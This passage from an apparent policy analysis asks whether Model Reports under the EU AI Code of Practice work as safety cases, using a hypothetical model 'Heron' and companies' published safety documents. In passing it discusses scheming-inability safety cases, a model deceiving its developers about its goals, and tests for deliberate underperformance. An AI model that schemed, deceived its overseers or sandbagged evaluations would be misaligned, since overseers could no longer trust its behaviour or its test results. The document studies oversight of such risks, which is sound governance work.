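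The gap remains when nobody has evidence about where the limit should be. The developer might justify 60% with careful expert opinion, and the AI Office might doubt the figure but be unable to show that it is wrong. The duty to keep the Framework state of the art does not help if every leading company relies on similar guesses. The yearly assessment might not help either, because the company conducts it and could repeat the reasoning behind the original limit.

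The mistake is slow to show up after release. If Heron raised the chance of a catastrophic attack by one percentage point a year, there would still be a 99% chance of no such attack in the first year. If the increase were a hundred times smaller, that chance would be 99.99%. A year without an attack is almost equally likely in both cases, so it is very weak evidence of whether the limit was right. Near misses and small-scale misuse may be more informative, if the developer detects them.

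A poor limit in a Framework also affects the Model Report for every model the company assesses for that risk, but a successful challenge to the limit would correct all the later reports. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make companies' safety choices visible without requiring particular choices. It could reveal that Heron's developer uses a limit of 60% where a competitor uses 40%, but somebody would still need evidence, such as an uplift study, to show which limit was right.

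## Does a model report contain a safety case's argument?

A Model Report must cover nearly every part of a safety case, but only Measure 7.2 requires the company to connect its evidence to its conclusion, by justifying in detail why the model's risks are acceptable. The table compares the Code with the four components of a safety case in Buhl and colleagues' paper, and with four things that safety engineers also expect.

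| Element | Where the Code covers it | What it does not expressly require |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Description of the model and its expected use (7.1); conditions under which the justification fails (7.2) | An expiry date |
| Objectives | Risk tiers and other acceptance criteria (4.1), in the Framework | A limit stated as a probability of harm |
| Argument | Detailed justification (7.2) | A breakdown into smaller claims |
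| Evidence | Test results and safeguards (7.3); outside reports (7.4) | An explanation of why each test predicts real-world behaviour |
| Assumptions | Assumptions about how people will use the model (7.3) | Simplifications built into the tests |
| Defeaters | Limitations of safeguards (7.3) | Answers to known objections |
| Confidence | Safety margin (4.1) | How sure the company is of its reasoning |
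| Upkeep | Monitoring (3.5) and updates (7.6) | A link between what the company monitors and what it claims |

### Scope, objectives, arguments and evidence

Buhl and colleagues say the scope of a safety case should include a detailed specification of the system and its users' access to it, the changes that would require a new safety case, and any other limits, such as an expiry date. A Model Report covers most of this, although its description of the architecture can be high-level. It doesn't need an expiry date, but updates every six months have much the same effect for a company's most capable models.

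Heron's developer cannot assess every scenario one by one, because people may use the model for almost anything, whereas a level crossing serves one road. Buhl and colleagues suggest that safety cases for more capable models may have to cover particular applications instead of a general release. The Code lets a company narrow a release in this way, for instance by admitting only vetted users at first.

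A safety case's objectives define what "safe enough" means. Regulators usually set them, but if the developer sets them, reviewers should assess its choice. Buhl and colleagues call a capability threshold a "proxy-based" objective because it is based on something related to the risk rather than the risk itself. They expect early safety cases to rely on proxies and later ones to use more direct measures of risk.

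The Code requires both kinds of measurement but does not expressly require the company to explain how they relate. In Heron's report, the company could rate the biological risk as "moderate" and show that Heron stays below 60% without explaining how the two are connected.

Buhl and colleagues describe three broad strategies for a safety case's argument, inspired by European railway rules. A developer can estimate the risk directly, compare the system with another one, or follow recognised guidelines. A developer that estimates the risk directly can argue that its model cannot cause serious harm, that safeguards prevent it from doing so, that the model reliably behaves well, or that other AI systems have verified its behaviour.

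These strategies need different evidence, but the Code does not require a company to say which one it is using. The comparison of Heron's risk with and without safeguards still strongly suggests which strategy is in use. Buhl and colleagues expect inability arguments to become less central as models improve, and they warn that developers lack well-established methods for supporting the alternatives.

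They also hold that a safety case must justify the company's framework as well as show that the company followed it, so a reviewer under the Code has to read both the framework and the model report.

The Code's most demanding requirements concern evidence, and some are more specific than those in Buhl and colleagues' work. When testers assess how much Heron could help an attacker, they must draw out its abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and give it tools that match those its customers are likely to connect. The Code also indicates what qualifies someone as a tester, such as a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field.

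Appendix 3 of the Code requires tests to be informative about the model's behaviour outside the test, but Measure 7.3 does not expressly require the report to explain why they are. The third draft of the Code required larger companies to give this explanation.

### Assumptions, defeaters, confidence and upkeep

Every safety case relies on simplifications. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) want developers to list these simplifications, called "felicitous falsehoods" in the paper, and show that each is true enough for the decision. The researchers tried this on an imaginary robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its products, and they rated searching for such simplifications among the most valuable additions to current practice. One of Heron's simplifications is that written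 answers about laboratory problems can stand in for laboratory work. The Code requires an explanation of assumptions about how people will use Heron and build it into products, but that requirement doesn't cover this simplification, which is about how Heron is tested.

A robotics company in that position would also need to know what assumptions the model's developer had made, so that its product did not violate them. The same researchers note that frontier developers do not currently give customers a safety case for the model as a component. Model Reports go to the AI Office, so they will not fill that gap unless developers also share them with customers.

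Safety engineers search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument, and then either resolve them or explain why the remaining doubt is small. A Signatory has to state the limitations of its safeguards, but no Measure requires it to answer the objections it knows about. Nobody outside the company has to look for objections before release either. Independent external evaluators test the model under Appendix 3.5, but they could do that well without seeing the justification.

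A developer can claim that an event is very unlikely and still be unsure of the claim. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, compare this with a weather forecaster who predicts sun and is right 19 times out of 20. They examined a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. The fragment had seven parts, all of which had to hold. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each part, since 0.993^7 is about 0.95. The calculation treats the parts as independent, and an argument with several lines of support for the same claim might reach 95% with less confidence in each part.

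The Code deals with uncertainty mainly through the safety margin. Heron's 15-point margin allows for better prompting and tools, but does little to address the possibility that the tasks measure the wrong thing. The developer does not have to state how confident it is in its reasoning. Requiring a number would be unwise because Barrett, Fox and colleagues found credible figures hard to produce, although trying to produce one can improve a safety case. Adding a sentence on which step the developer trusts least would take little effort and would help the AI Office decide where to look.

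Buhl and colleagues describe a safety case as a document that developers start during design and maintain throughout the system's life. If it includes an estimate of how often a model refuses harmful requests, the developer should track the actual rate after release. The Code requires monitoring and suggests methods such as bug bounties, user feedback and searches of public forums, but it does not require the company to choose what it monitors based on its claims. For Heron, the obvious figure to track is the gain from new prompting methods and tools. If that gain had reached 12 points after three months, the allowance of 15 would look too small. Monitoring under the Code also ends when the company takes the model off the market, although people who have downloaded a copy can keep using it.

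### Heron's biological risk as a safety case

If Heron's developer turned the biological part of its report into an explicit safety case, the top claim would be that the risk of Heron helping someone carry out a biological attack is acceptable. Under the developer's approach, at least six smaller claims would have to be true.

| Claim | Evidence | Where the Code asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has considered the realistic ways in which Heron could help an attacker | Risk scenarios and models of how each leads to harm | Measures 2.2 and 3.3, with the results in the report (7.3) |
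| The laboratory tasks measure the help that matters most in those scenarios | Design of the tasks; scores of human experts and novices | Appendix 3.1 requires validity; the report describes the tasks (7.3) |
| The score of 35% is the best that Heron can do today | Elicitation methods, testers' time and access, sample outputs | Measure 7.3 |
| Later improvements will add no more than 15 points | Gains that earlier models made after release | Details of the safety margin (7.2) |
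| A model below 60% adds too little danger to make the risk unacceptable | Studies with volunteers; expert judgement | Measure 4.1, in the Framework |
| People will use Heron under the conditions that the tests assumed | Expected uses, access rules, monitoring | Measures 7.1 to 7.3 |

If the developer had 90% confidence in each claim and they were independent, it could have only 53% confidence in all six.

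The Code has a place for every claim in the table, but it is less clear about the steps that connect those claims. Two of these steps are easy to leave out. One is the inference from a score on written tasks to how much help a real attacker would get.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, found that different measures of how much an AI model helps people plan attacks can disagree. The researchers asked people with little relevant training to plan attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. Some had access to an AI model and others only to public tools such as a search engine. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which group had written them.

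On one measure, the model gave expert-level instructions for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But when the researchers compared the plans, they confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons. A company that rated only the instructions would have seen a warning in all four fields. Gupta and colleagues therefore insist on separating preliminary warning signs from confirmed findings of risk. Even with their comparison, a company would still have to argue that better plans mean greater risk in practice, because nobody tried to carry them out.

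Other evidence about biology is less reassuring. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with access to language models often performed as well as experts or better on computer-based tasks, and that the models' safeguards did little to stop them. Although this does not show that the novices could have done the physical work, it weakens any argument that Heron is safe because attackers lack expertise. A Signatory that had relied on that argument would have reason to update its report.

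The other step a report could leave out is explaining why the six claims are enough. Heron's tasks concern laboratory work, but an attacker must also obtain materials and deploy the weapon, stages that Gupta and colleagues' experts scored separately. If Heron is much better at helping with those stages than with laboratory work, it could be dangerous even at 35%. The example of the lorry that stalls on the level crossing illustrates the same problem.

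A short version of the developer's justification might read: "Heron completed 35% of the tasks. With a safety margin of 15 points, its score remains below our limit of 60%. We therefore consider the biological risk acceptable." Even if the rest of the report described the tests exactly as Measure 7.3 requires, a reader would have no reason to believe that the tasks predict real help, or that help with other stages doesn't matter.

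A fuller version might cite a study in which volunteers assisted by a model that scored 55% did no better at supervised laboratory work than volunteers with a search engine. It would explain why that work included the hardest steps, and add evidence that Heron's advice on the other stages was no better than what anyone can find online. A reviewer could challenge this version on several points, such as how many volunteers took part and how much time they had.

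The developer might argue that the short version is detailed enough when read alongside the Framework and the test descriptions. The AI Office could not quote the dropped "chain of reasoning" clause, but it could still reply that relevant facts in two documents do not justify a conclusion unless one of the documents explains how those facts support it.

### Arguing from an earlier model

A company can also justify a model by comparing it with one that it already considers safe. Under Appendix 2 of the European Commission's text, a "safe reference model" must meet three conditions:

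- It went on the market before the publication of the safety chapter, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
- The company knows enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the company's own models.
- The company has no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

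A new model may then count as "similarly safe or safer" if:

- the company foresees no materially different way in which the harm could happen;
- the model scores no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible error or a minor increase that does not materially raise the risk;
- the company knows of no difference in design, tools, tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk is materially higher.

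The company must allow a wide enough margin for measurement errors and for gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. It compares the models separately for each risk, so a successor to Heron could qualify on the risk of biological weapons but not on the risk of cyberattacks.

The successor still needs a Model Report, which must explain how the model meets the conditions. Besides being exempt from outside testing and six-monthly updates, the company does not have to give independent evaluators free access after release to study a risk on which the model qualifies.

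Arguments of this kind can be sound. Suppose the railway wants to build a second level crossing of the same design elsewhere on the line. It can rely on the safety case for the existing crossing if that crossing is safe and the two are alike in everything that affects the chance of a collision. Identical barriers would not be enough if only the new crossing were next to a school.

For AI models, the comparison is most convincing when a company releases a smaller version of a model it has fully assessed, for the same customers, and the smaller version scores lower on every relevant test. It is much less convincing when the reference model dates from before July 2025, because such a model can qualify without a risk assessment under the Code, as long as the company has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A company that has never looked for such grounds may well meet this condition.

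Small differences could also add up. Suppose the developer releases five successors to Heron, each scoring two points higher on the laboratory tasks than the model before. The developer compares each new model only with the one before it and treats each increase as minor.

| Model | Score | Increase over previous model | Increase over Heron | Score with safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 35% | – | – | 50% |
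| Heron 2 | 37% | 2 points | 2 points | 52% |
| Heron 3 | 39% | 2 points | 4 points | 54% |
| Heron 4 | 41% | 2 points | 6 points | 56% |
| Heron 5 | 43% | 2 points | 8 points | 58% |
| Heron 6 | 45% | 2 points | 10 points | 60% |

Heron 6 reaches the limit, and the developer may not release it as it stands, because the acceptance criteria apply to every model regardless of how it compares with others. But by then the developer could have released four successors without any outside evaluation of their biological risk. The limit also stops only the increases that the tasks measure. If each model were slightly better than the last at planning long experiments without human help, and no tier covered that ability, each comparison might fail to reveal a material change.

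The text of Appendix 2 arguably forbids such a chain. A reference model from after July 2025 must have completed the full risk assessment, and the appendix refers to the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of that assessment for models that relied on a comparison. On this reading, Heron 2 cannot serve as a reference because it did not complete the full assessment, so the developer must compare every successor with Heron itself. The developer could reply that Heron 2 completed everything the Code required of it. The AI Office's reading fits the purpose of the Code better, but an explicit rule would have been safer.

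If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or to do the work it skipped. A serious incident involving Heron might therefore undermine the comparisons for several later models at once. The company would still have to act sooner if the incident also showed that the later models' own risks were unacceptable.

### The criticism from safety engineering

Safety cases for AI may fall short of what other industries mean by the term. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) examine work by AI companies, the UK's AI Security Institute and other researchers, including Buhl and colleagues. They point out that this literature recommends safety cases because other safety-critical industries use them. If AI developers adopt the name without the methods, that reason no longer applies. The Code does not adopt the name, but the same objection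 applies to anyone who calls a Model Report a de facto safety case.

Their main complaint is that AI safety cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe because tests found no serious problem. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and testing is only one step. A developer should likewise explain what it did about a hazard when it chose the training data, the architecture and the training method.

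This applies in part to Model Reports. Signatories must assess risk throughout a model's life, and their reports must describe every safety mitigation, including any filtering of the training data. But they don't have to provide the justification until the model goes on the market, and they can give a high-level account of how they trained it. For example, they don't have to explain why they chose an architecture that makes the model's reasoning harder to read, although they must disclose such a change if it affects the mitigations.

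The comparison with aircraft has limits. Engineers can predict fairly well how a design decision will affect an engine. As Buhl and colleagues note, even developers lack a mechanistic understanding of their models, so they have to rely more on tests. A record of careful training decisions would be useful, but it would not be enough to show that Heron is safe.

Feakins and colleagues also criticise how AI safety cases identify hazards. Many of these cases cover only catastrophes. The researchers ask whether a model with badly specified goals is a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage, and who decides that. The Code does better because its list of possible sources of risk includes unreliable performance and discriminatory bias as well as dangerous capabilities. But the legal definition of systemic risk still leaves out harms that do not depend on the most advanced capabilities.

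Another criticism, which applies more directly to Model Reports, is that a safety case can offer evidence for a claim without explaining how the evidence supports it. One published template does this for the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Heron's developer would do much the same if it reported its test results and called the risk acceptable without explaining why the results justify that judgment.

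The researchers warn that this can lead to "paper safety", in which a safety case rubber-stamps a decision. To avoid it, they want developers to eliminate hazards where they can, reduce the others, and record what risk remains and who accepts it. A Model Report shows roughly how much risk remains, but it does not have to name the person who accepted it.

The example from Feakins and colleagues shows how hard it is to complete the argument. Its top claim is that an AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The argument covers two hazards: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, and a model that deceives its developers about its goals. For each hazard, it sets out controls during development, at release and afterwards, with evidence for each control. They write that this shows the developer has controlled the hazards "as thoroughly as possible". A developer could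 do that and still have a dangerous model, so the example also needs an argument that the controls are good enough.

### A safety case or structured documentation?

People who think Model Reports are safety cases in substance can point out that Measure 7.2 requires a company to justify a claim about an outcome, and that the remaining Measures supply the evidence. Buhl and colleagues' definition of a safety case does not require a diagram or numbered claims.

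A published safety case can also lack things that the Code requires. In 2025 Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the safety case did not define "severe harm", make clear whether it covered the model alone or also the tools around it, or state what behaviour would make it invalid. The Code requires a Signatory to define measurable tiers, describe the model's versions and uses, and list the conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

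The same review also supports the opposite view, because the reviewers could attack Google DeepMind's reasoning only where the company had published it alongside its test results and conclusion. Google DeepMind argued in part that a model would need the stealth of a top human to cause severe harm, since ordinary oversight stops human employees from causing it. The reviewers answered with two accidents that required no stealth: a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and a 2012 software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own financial threshold for severe harm, $1 billion.

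The best reason to call a Model Report structured documentation is that most of what Measures 7.1 to 7.5 require is decision-relevant information, and Buhl and colleagues write that a safety case is "not just a collection of decision-relevant information". A company can supply all of this information and compare a score with a limit it set itself, without disclosing the premises that matter most. On this view, a good company may well send the AI Office a safety case, but the Code does not require it to.

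Supporters of the first view can reply that this describes a bad report rather than the Code's requirements. Industrial safety cases also contain many pages of description, and an operator that leaves out the reasoning has written a poor safety case, but the rules may still require that reasoning. The reply is convincing as long as the AI Office interprets "detailed justification" to include the reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion.

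## What do the documents published so far show?

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all publish documents on the safety of their most capable models. None appears to have published the Model Report it gives the AI Office, or a document labelled as the summary that Measure 10.2 sometimes requires. In the documents they do publish, some of the companies argue from test results to a conclusion about risk, at least in places. They are much vaguer about safety margins and about what would prove their conclusions wrong.

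### What the companies publish

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026. The company presents the document as both the public summary of its Framework under the Code and the framework required by California's law on frontier AI. OpenAI says it records the results of its risk assessments in a Model Report and publishes details in "system cards", the safety documents that AI companies release with new models.

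OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published on 31 July, two days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, gives a broader account of the company's alignment with EU rules. It cites OpenAI's pre-release testing, system cards, network of outside testers, public model specification and two governance frameworks. OpenAI's *EU AI Act*, a help page for customers, links to the same frameworks, system cards and summaries of training data. Neither page offers a Model Report or a summary of one, so the system card is the nearest public equivalent.

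Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model family and a risk report every three to six months. In the risk reports, it explains whether it should continue to develop and deploy its systems given their risks, and it lets independent outsiders review the reports. Their purpose is similar to that of Measure 7.2, but a risk report covers the company's systems in general, while a Model Report covers one model or a few linked ones.

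On Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page, Google directs readers to its safety reports for full results and to its model cards for summaries. The latest safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), has almost the same title as the document in the first draft of the Code. Google may have based this report on the Model Report for Gemini 4 Argon, but the similar title does not establish that.

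In its June 2026 framework, xAI (2026) promises to document the results of its risk assessments but does not say who will read them. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), released in April, gives methods and results for all four risks that every Signatory must consider.

A summary under Measure 10.2 may still exist. Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI have also signed the Code, and a company could treat its system card as the summary without labelling it as one. Some companies may not have had to publish a summary, because the Code requires publication only where it is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

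Readers also have to work out which rules a company applied. Anthropic and OpenAI each have one framework for legal compliance and another for their voluntary safety policy. OpenAI warns that its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. In the compliance framework, systemic risks include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Google has kept a single framework, and the newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* argues that the other two companies did not need to separate theirs.

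### Three documents read against Measure 7.2

The table shows whether three documents contain the claim, safety margin and failure conditions that Measure 7.2 requires, and reasoning that connects test results to the claim. The first is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September and quoted here from its executive summary. The others are the frameworks of OpenAI and xAI, which both companies present as following the Code. A framework cannot contain a verdict on a particular model, so the last two columns show what OpenAI and xAI commit to arguing.

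| Element | Anthropic's system card | OpenAI's framework | xAI's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that the risk is acceptable | "the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low" | "We document a justification" for why the risks are acceptable | Proceeds only if risks "are determined to be acceptable" |
| Safety margin | "a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks" | "appropriate safety margins" | "a margin of security" |
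| Conditions under which the conclusion fails | None stated beside the conclusions | Promises to document "reasonably foreseeable conditions" | Reassesses if use or integrations "materially increase risk" |
| Reasoning from tests to the claim | Weaknesses "limit its ability to substitute for scarce human expertise" | "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" | "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence" |

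Anthropic's reasoning is easiest to follow on chemical and biological weapons. The company distinguishes two levels of capability, CB-1 for making known weapons and CB-2 for making novel ones. It judged that an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, fell short of CB-2 because of certain weaknesses. Opus 5.5 performed similarly in the tests and did not improve on several of those weaknesses, which limit how far it could replace scarce human experts. Anthropic therefore treats Opus 5.5 as being at CB-1 but not CB-2.

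This argument is useful because a reviewer could challenge it. For example, Opus 5.5 may have improved on some of the weaknesses, and the reviewer could ask whether the remaining ones are enough to keep it out of CB-2. The summary is less helpful on CB-1. Opus 5.5 has CB-1 capabilities, so the case for releasing it depends largely on its safeguards. In the summary, Anthropic writes only that these are the same safeguards it used for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which is reassuring only if they were good enough for those models.

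Anthropic's claim about misalignment (the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend) gives the size of the risk but no reason why a "low" risk of catastrophe is acceptable. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised its estimate from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. It is a good sign that new evidence changed the published estimate, but the two summaries do not show how much further it would have to rise before Anthropic stopped releasing models.

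Anthropic refers readers to its August 2026 risk report, which came out before Opus 5.5, for the reasoning behind "low". The report may well contain a full argument, but somebody still has to show that the argument applies to Opus 5.5. Anthropic seems to have handled this in its November card for Fable 5.2 by describing changes from an earlier assessment, since *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses that part of the card as a "delta".

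The "wider safety margin" in the table also covers less than the margin in the Code. Anthropic has made its filters stricter against jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards) while it works on reducing false alarms. This makes one safeguard less likely to fail, but it does not allow for the possibility that the testers underestimated the model, as a margin under the Code must.

OpenAI handles weak testing better. It treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. If Heron's developer did the same, the burden would be on the developer to show that Heron was below the 60% limit. However, OpenAI gives this as an example of what it has done, not as a rule for every model, and it does not say how large any margin is.

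OpenAI defines three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and for loss of control. A more serious gap is that OpenAI does not state in this document at which tier a risk becomes unacceptable, or which safeguards a model needs at each tier. For example, a model in the second cyber tier might automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", but a reader cannot tell from the document whether OpenAI would release such a model to the public, or with what safeguards. The full Framework has to cover this, and OpenAI's voluntary policy may do so as well.

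OpenAI sets out no tiers for harmful manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory". The Code requires measurable tiers for this risk, so OpenAI has not done what it agreed to do unless the full Framework contains tiers that the public summary leaves out. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than tests before release. That may be true of influence campaigns, which a company can often detect only once they are running, but the company still has to justify the risk as acceptable by the time it releases the model.

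In its sections on risk management, xAI refers to "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" but does not define any tiers. Two consecutive sentences also match OpenAI's framework word for word, including the one about incorporating "appropriate safety margins". Both companies may have good reasons for their margins, but the shared wording does not show what they are. xAI is more specific about timing and commits to a full risk assessment at least once a year. The Code usually requires a new version of the report on a company's most capable models every six months, so the AI Office could reasonably ask what new evidence the versions between full assessments would contain.

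Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon is arranged more like a safety case than any of the three documents in the table. The eight headings in its part on CBRN weapons start with threat modelling, then cover assessments against Google's capability levels, outside testing, and whether the model might have recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed, and end with a conclusion. This order makes sense because a reviewer needs to know how an attack might happen before judging whether the tests measure the right thing. No heading in this part mentions a safety margin or conditions under which the conclusion would fail, although Google may discuss both under other headings.

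Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* also addresses the step from capability to harm. It assesses cyber risk by considering how far the model could reduce the cost of a high-impact attack. A fall in the cost of attacks is closer to actual harm than a score on hacking exercises, and the company can use it as a basis for argument in its justification.

Even a clear argument is hard to assess if outsiders cannot check the evidence. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing tools, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to customers. The analysis found similar practices across the industry. The AI Office is better placed to check the evidence because it can ask companies for information that is not public.

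*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* suggests a good test for a system card, which is whether an outside reader can trace a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards, and then to the remaining risk. Anthropic's summary passes the first part of this test for novel weapons. The two frameworks cannot pass it because they contain no measurements.

The shortcomings of the public documents don't show that the companies' Model Reports are weak. The AI Office receives the reports without the redactions that companies may make for the public, and some omissions have a good reason. For instance, a precise list of the conditions under which a filter fails could help an attacker. OpenAI writes that it documents such conditions, so its reports may contain what its public documents lack. A convincing system card is also weak evidence of a convincing report, because a company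 could rely on different arguments in each.

### Did companies already do what the Code requires?

Before the Code was final, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared companies' public documents with the safety part of its third draft. For each measure in that part, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* collects relevant passages from documents such as safety frameworks and model cards. It covers more than a dozen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

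Stelling and colleagues found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. This counts against the complaint that the Code's drafters invented duties that no company had ever thought practical. It does not show that five companies already met each duty, and the researchers stress that they were not assessing legal compliance. They also took no position on whether the measures were good.

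The method is better at finding topics that companies have addressed than at showing how well they have addressed them. If somebody repeated the exercise today, the sentence that OpenAI and xAI share would count as precedent for safety margins from two companies, although it doesn't specify the size of either company's margins.

The comparison came out on 11 July 2025, one day after the final Code, so it does not cover the last changes to the text, such as the removal of the "chain of reasoning" clause. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) used the final text a few months later. It covers eight companies but names frameworks for only five: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. For subjects such as release decisions and responsibility for risk, it lists what those frameworks contain next to the corresponding Measures.

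Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what companies had reported about their testing of eight models with the Code's standard for elicitation. It looked for practices such as varying the computing power a model may use on a task, or giving it better tools. A company can't pass this kind of check as easily with general wording, because it has to have described something it did.

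Both comparisons are now out of date for the largest signatories. Anthropic published its compliance framework in December 2025 and revised its voluntary policy in February 2026. Google, OpenAI and xAI issued new or revised frameworks between April and June 2026. In early 2025, a passage resembling the draft Code suggested that a company had adopted a practice for its own reasons, but a similar passage in the newer documents may show only that the company has read the Code. xAI, for example, credits the Code in its footnotes for the company's terminology and initial choice of risks.

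### Comparing biological risks

Publishing every Model Report in full would not make the reports easy to compare. GovAI's October 2026 study reached a similar conclusion about biological risk, finding that the current requirements leave companies considerable discretion over how they evaluate this risk, document it and communicate it to the AI Office. Companies have especially wide discretion over documentation because the Code provides no template.

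Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds are hard to compare. Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's second CBRN tier both concern known weapons, while CB-2 and the third tier largely concern novel ones. The levels look equivalent, but OpenAI defines its second tier by how much a model helps a novice with basic technical training, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's summary of its Opus 5.5 results gives no such baseline for CB-1. One company could therefore place a model at the lower level when the other would not, and a reader could not tell whether a difference in classification came from the models or the definitions.

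Another advantage of OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline is that small gains from successive models add up in the results. If a company instead compared each model with the best tools on the market at the time, every new model might seem to add little, even as the total help available to an attacker grew.

GovAI makes nine recommendations, and gives priority to these five:

- Companies should evaluate the biological risks of "trusted access" programmes, which give selected users access on special terms.
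- They should have procedures for monitoring biological risk after release, passing warnings up to management and reporting incidents.
- They should report how well their safeguards work against biological misuse, including against people who try to get round them.
- They should link each capability threshold to a named response.
- They should report in a standard format how much a model adds to people's ability to cause biological harm.

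Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model that the company offers under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic therefore has to make two different safety arguments from the same test results. It can rely on the safeguards for Fable, but for Mythos it has to rely more on its checks of the organisations it admits and on how well they protect their access. Google and OpenAI also run trusted access programmes, so the same issue arises for their models.

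Linking thresholds to responses would fill the gap in OpenAI's public tiers. If OpenAI wrote that a model in the second CBRN tier must have certain filters before release, a reviewer could check whether the filters were in place and argue about whether they were enough. Reporting how well safeguards work would provide evidence for that argument. It would also help reviewers assess a model like Opus 5.5, which already has the capabilities at the lower level and depends on safeguards to keep the risk down.

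A standard format would do less for the argument within a single report. With one, the AI Office might learn that novices gained twice as much from one company's model as from another's, but somebody would still have to explain how large a gain is too large. A format could also become outdated, or encourage companies to stop looking for dangers it does not cover. The drafters had a similar concern about numerical targets, which they feared companies would game.

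Companies can follow many of these recommendations now, because GovAI wrote them as ways to meet requirements that the Code states only in general terms. Others would require the AI Office to issue new guidance or revise the Code.

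## What can the AI Office do with a model report?

The AI Office can question a Model Report, test the model it describes and, in serious cases, tell the company to withdraw that model. It cannot stop a release just by withholding its approval, because neither the Code nor the AI Act includes an approval step like the one for offshore platforms.

Two changes to the rules in the summer of 2026 did not add an approval step. On 16 June the European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The Commission's online edition of the Act marks the Omnibus's changes and shows none in the articles on information requests, evaluations and corrective measures. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026),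 dated 20 July, sets out how the Commission gets access to models and conducts cases that may end in a fine. It does not require approval, but it gives the Commission an emergency power to keep a model off the market.

### When enforcement began

Providers have had to meet their duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers in the meantime. It still prefers these talks, but may use its formal powers where they are not enough.

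Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025. The European Commission (2025) counts everything a provider does to a model after its large initial training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A company that released a model in July 2025 and has kept improving it could argue that even the newest version has until August 2027. A competitor that released a similar model in September 2025 does not get this extra time.

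### How the AI Office learns of a problem

Under Article 88, only the Commission can enforce the duties of general-purpose model providers, which it does through the AI Office. National authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers when they need help with their own work, according to the Future of Life Institute's overview of the enforcement rules. Article 89 lets the AI Office monitor whether providers comply with the Act, including whether they adhere to approved codes. The AI Office can therefore check a Model Report against the Code without first suspecting a breach.

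Suppose the biological part of Heron's report contains only the short justification from earlier, which compares the test score with the limit but leaves out why the tasks predict real help and whether Heron helps with other stages of an attack. AI Office staff could notice both omissions by reading the report.

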